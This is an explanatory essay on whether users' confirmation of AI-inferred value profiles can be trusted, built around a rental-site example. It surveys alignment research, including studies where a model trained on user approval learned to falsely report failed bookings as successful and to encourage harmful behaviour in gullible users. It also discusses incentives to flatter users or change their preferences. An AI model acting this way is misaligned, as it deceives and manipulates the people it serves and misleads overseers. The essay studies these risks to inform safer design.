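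The site has to choose the alternatives, though, and its choice can influence the answer. Ruth might pick a higher figure from a list that runs from 75 to 300 euros than from one that runs from 30 to 90. Evidence on whether people can recognize their own weights is also mixed, and the results from British doctors are discouraging. But comparisons can reveal doubts that a yes-or-no question would miss, as when most people preferred their own chart of their values to an AI's.

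Ruth may find it easier to judge a choice between two flats than a figure for the value of her time. The site could show her the choices it would make for her, using pairs of flats for which the possible figures lead to different choices. Suppose one flat is 225 euros cheaper but 20 minutes farther from work. She should take the cheaper flat if ten minutes are worth 75 euros to her, and the closer one if they are worth 150. The site would have to print the rent and the travel time in the same size, or it would repeat the mistake that may have caused the wrong estimate.

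This method has a drawback too, because a few examples can't cover everything a profile implies. Ruth might approve of every choice on the screen and still object to the reason behind them, as some participants in the food-donation study objected to models that predicted their answers well. Those participants compared their models for at least an hour, and few people will do that for a rental site.

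People who notice an error are more likely to say so if objecting is easy. Telling users how often the site is wrong may also help, judging by the experiment with the incompetent researcher. The site should also show where an estimate came from. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that links each inference about a ChatGPT user to the messages behind it. In their example, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave note and mentions that she can send a client some work that night. The tool infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while sick. She can see what she wrote and reply that she was only being polite.

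The reactions Monteiro and colleagues recorded suggest that systems should give users separate buttons to block an inference, correct it and limit who can use it. People would probably reject accurate profiles more often if objecting were this easy.

The site could also ask again a month later, in case Ruth was in a hurry or a strange mood the first time. If her two answers were independent, a second "yes" to the weak question would raise the chance that the profile is right from 73% to 77%. In practice it would add less, because whatever led her to accept a wrong figure once may do so again. Her first "yes" may also have changed her preferences, since false feedback about people's political views still had some effect after a week. To detect such a change, the site would need to compare her with similar users who had never seen a profile. Repeated requests for confirmation may also lead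 people to stop reading the question.

The most direct way to find out how often people accept false profiles is to show them profiles with deliberate errors. If 100 users each see such a profile and 80 accept it, the true acceptance rate is probably between 72% and 88%. The deliberate errors have to resemble the system's real ones, because someone who catches an absurd error may still miss a subtle one.

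This method deceives people about themselves, and some might start to believe the false profile. The site should try it only on volunteers who know that some profiles will be false, correct every error afterward, and never act on a false profile. Volunteers who expect errors will probably catch more of them than ordinary users do, so the test may underestimate how many errors ordinary users miss. A gentler version would ask people to choose flats for an imaginary client whose priorities the researchers had assigned. The researchers would then know the right weights without misleading people about their own values, although people may recognize a client's priorities more or less easily than their own.

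### Tests of questions and interfaces

Published tests of such interfaces mostly measure how well a system predicts people's answers, not how often people accept a false profile. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 interview some of their 388 participants for up to five minutes about which online articles they liked, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 asked some people open-ended questions, asked others yes-or-no questions, and had a third group judge invented cases. Other participants wrote a short description of their preferences, and some in the article task only labeled examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

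Interviews usually led to better predictions than people's own descriptions. Yes-or-no questions did better than descriptions in all three subject areas, though the study was too small to establish this for the moral questions. Participants found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less. For email addresses, only the invented cases clearly improved on predictions made with no information about the person, which gives some support for showing users concrete choices.

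Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed people's views. For each new case, about the same share of people said yes whether GPT-4 had interviewed them or they had written a description. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because the shares would also stay the same if the interviews moved equal numbers of people toward "yes" and toward "no". GPT-4 also only asked questions in this experiment, whereas a confirmation screen could influence people by telling them what they value.

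Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to influence people's answers on purpose. Any system that learns from choices relies on an assumption about how people choose, and they tried to get people to choose that way rather than change the assumption.

Their participants watched pairs of short clips of a vehicle on a grid. It lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Someone comparing two clips could count the points in each or judge how good the driver's decisions were. These standards can conflict. The researchers give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is a bad decision. They taught everyone the scoring rules first, so they knew which values a learning system should recover.

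Showing people each clip's score under one of the standards moved their answers toward that standard, although nobody told them to use it. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. With nine people per version, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers toward counting points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made no statistically significant difference. In a version with random tunnels, a question designed to promote one standard significantly moved people toward a different one.

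The most relevant result for a confirmation screen is that answers can fit a model better and still lead to worse estimates. After ten people had learned to count points, their answers fitted a model that assumes people count points much better than an untrained group's did. But the system learned worse values from the trained group's answers when it used that model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a weakness of the model, which can't always determine the values from such answers.

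Outside the laboratory, nobody could check the learned values against the right ones. Suppose Ruth doesn't care how long a commute is until it exceeds 40 minutes. A site that taught her to value commuting time in euros per minute might get more consistent answers and a more confident "yes" from her, while missing the 40-minute threshold she actually uses.

### Systems that gain from a "yes"

Suppose the company rewards its system whenever a user accepts a profile. With the weak question, 90.5% of users say yes. This would rise to 95% if the system made every profile right, but also if it found a flattering wording that made wrong profiles as acceptable as right ones. The reward would be the same, but in the second case a "yes" would leave the site's confidence at 70%, the same as before the user answered.

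The system could also do better by changing users until the profile fits them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen without anyone intending it. Most training methods assume that a person would always score a given outcome the same way. Carroll and colleagues instead let the score depend on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

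In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, so he scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's scores as he gives them will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, and from then on he will sincerely approve of what it does.

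Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned them, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories even after he had changed his mind. Asking him again might not help, because if the system has kept him in one state of mind, he may repeat that he wants to stay there. Using only his final judgment is worse, since it ignores any objections he had along the way.

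Making the system plan only one step ahead removes some of these incentives but not all. Clickbait, for example, gets an immediate click but loses the user's trust later, so planning one step ahead strengthens the incentive to use it. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible goals for a system and found problems with all of them. One of their own proposals allows a system to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged from every state of mind the person could reach. In Bob's case, the only policy that meets this condition is doing nothing. These examples are theoretical, so they show that the incentive exists but not how often real systems would act on it.

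*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea by training the small language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book something for a user's trip, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip.

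In another task, simulated users asked the model for advice about problems such as drug use, and some gullible users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behavior. Even when these made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful behavior while still giving everyone else good advice. A company that looked only at average results could easily miss this. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations before training helped in some cases, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

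Language models played the users in these experiments, and the researchers chose what these simulated users would reward, so the results don't show how many real people would reward such behavior. But they do show that a training method can find a small group of easily influenced users even when it wasn't designed to look for them. A site that measures how often users accept false profiles should therefore check whether some users accept them much more often than others.

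*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a related incentive for assistants that work on many tasks. An assistant that tries to maximize its total score across tasks gains by persuading users to give it easier ones. Ruth, for instance, would be easier for her site to satisfy if she came to care only about rent, because the site could then ignore noise, light and travel time. The paper discusses designing assistants that have no preference between different sets of instructions, but says it is unclear how to do this at scale.

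A company can reduce the incentive by using a "yes" to decide what the system does next, but not to reward the system. The company could instead score the system on how well it predicts choices that users made before they saw any profile, since the system can no longer influence those choices. The scores would still reflect any bias in the original choices, such as the effect of the large type.

### What endorsement is for

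Personal agents launched in 2026 already buy things and send messages for their users, so a system may act on a profile of a user's values many times before anyone notices a mistake in it. Whether the user's confirmation of the profile is enough to justify acting on it depends on what the confirmation is supposed to do. It could be evidence that she already holds those values, help make them hers, or give the system permission to act on them.

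These views lead to different decisions when someone approves a profile that her behavior contradicts. Suppose the site reads Ruth's messages about how much she hates commuting and infers that saving ten minutes of travel is worth 150 euros a month to her. She approves this figure, but her clicks imply 75 euros.

If endorsement is evidence, the site has two conflicting measurements and should weigh them by how reliable each one is. Suppose her clicks alone imply a 30% chance that 150 is right. At the illustrative rates used earlier, a "yes" to the weak question would raise that chance only to 34%, while a "yes" to the better question would raise it to 55%. After a "yes" to the weak question, the site should probably keep using 75 for now. After a "yes" to the better one, it should gather more evidence before using either figure, perhaps by showing her the same flats without the large type.

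A user's clicks don't automatically override what she says about her values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that it is unclear why the preferences people reveal through their behavior should have any authority over what AI does. People choose things that harm them because they are misinformed or addicted, or because they care too little about the future. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. Gabriel considers, as one alternative, what a person would want if she were rational and informed. Both a user's clicks and her "yes" when asked to confirm an inferred value could be evidence of that.

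But a user's behavior and her confirmation can share the same bias. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may come to expect and want less. If Ruth grew up with little money, that might lead her both to choose cheap flats and to sincerely approve of a figure of 75 euros. The agreement between her behavior and her answer would then be weaker support than it seems. Gabriel also doesn't think being informed is enough, since a well-informed person can still want to harm herself or others.

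The evidence view also assumes that the user already had a preference to find. If Ruth constructs her preference on the spot, endorsing a figure may help form it. People have many partial preferences that conflict, and some of these are about their other preferences, such as a wish to be less thrifty. A system could combine them all into a single set of weights, letting the wish to be less thrifty reduce the weight on money. For Ruth, 100 euros originally counted for 2 and ten minutes for 1.5. If her wish to be less thrifty halves the weight on money to 1, ten minutes become worth 1.5 / 1 × 100 = 150 euros. A weaker wish might reduce the weight only to 1.5, making ten minutes worth 100 euros.

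On this view, 150 euros can be Ruth's value even though 75 predicts her clicks better. She resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The site should use 150 to recommend flats and 75 to predict which ones she will click.

If approving a value helps make it the user's own, then approval obtained through flattery might do so too. Anyone who holds this view has to say which influences are legitimate. Tan and colleagues note that this is hard, because people's values also change in ways they welcome, for instance when practicing an art teaches them to appreciate it. Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Many people dislike having a machine tell them who they are, so they might reject a profile they would happily have written themselves. Involving them in writing the profile would help, but would also give the system more opportunities to influence them.

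What the person is endorsing also matters. Klingefjord and colleagues define values as the criteria people use in making choices, excluding those that are only a means to something else. By this definition, a short commute probably isn't one of Ruth's values. She may want it so that she can have dinner with her daughter. If her employer let her work from home, a commute ten minutes shorter would be worth almost nothing to her, although her values would be the same. A site that had recorded only "150 euros, confirmed" would then keep recommending expensive flats near her office.

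If endorsement is permission, the site may use the 150 euros because Ruth told it to, even if her clicks suggest that 75 is more accurate. Similarly, a decorator may paint a room green at the request of a client who has always chosen blue. But permission requires understanding, so the site should first tell Ruth that her clicks imply a different figure and show her how the recommendations would change. Her permission also covers only ranking flats, not signing a lease or using the same figure to book her flights.

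Tan and colleagues' account fits this view well, although they don't present it as a theory of permission. They argue that AI should follow standards suited to its role instead of trying to match a person's preferences. On their account, a good assistant admits that it may not know what someone values and allows her values to change. It also recognizes that some options are hard to compare, such as life in a democracy with a risk of severe poverty and life in a country with material security but no political freedom. The assistant should help her make an informed choice without pretending to know which is better. Gabriel argues similarly that the task for whole societies is to find fair principles that people with different beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to discover the true moral theory.

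Permission is harder to interpret when people change their minds. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the latest permission always takes priority, Alice can't use the assistant to protect herself from temptation, but if the earlier one does, she loses the right to change her mind. Someone who treats endorsement as evidence would ask which request better reflects what she wants when she is thinking clearly, but the assistant may not be able to judge that well.

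The same problem would arise if Ruth kept clicking on cheap flats for a month after approving 150 euros. If her approval was evidence, each click should slightly lower the site's confidence in that figure, provided it has fixed the large type. If her approval helped make the figure hers, the clicks may be lapses, or she may have stopped endorsing it, and the site would have to ask her which. If she gave permission, the site should keep using 150 until she withdraws it. It could remind her that she can, but it shouldn't switch back to 75 without telling her.
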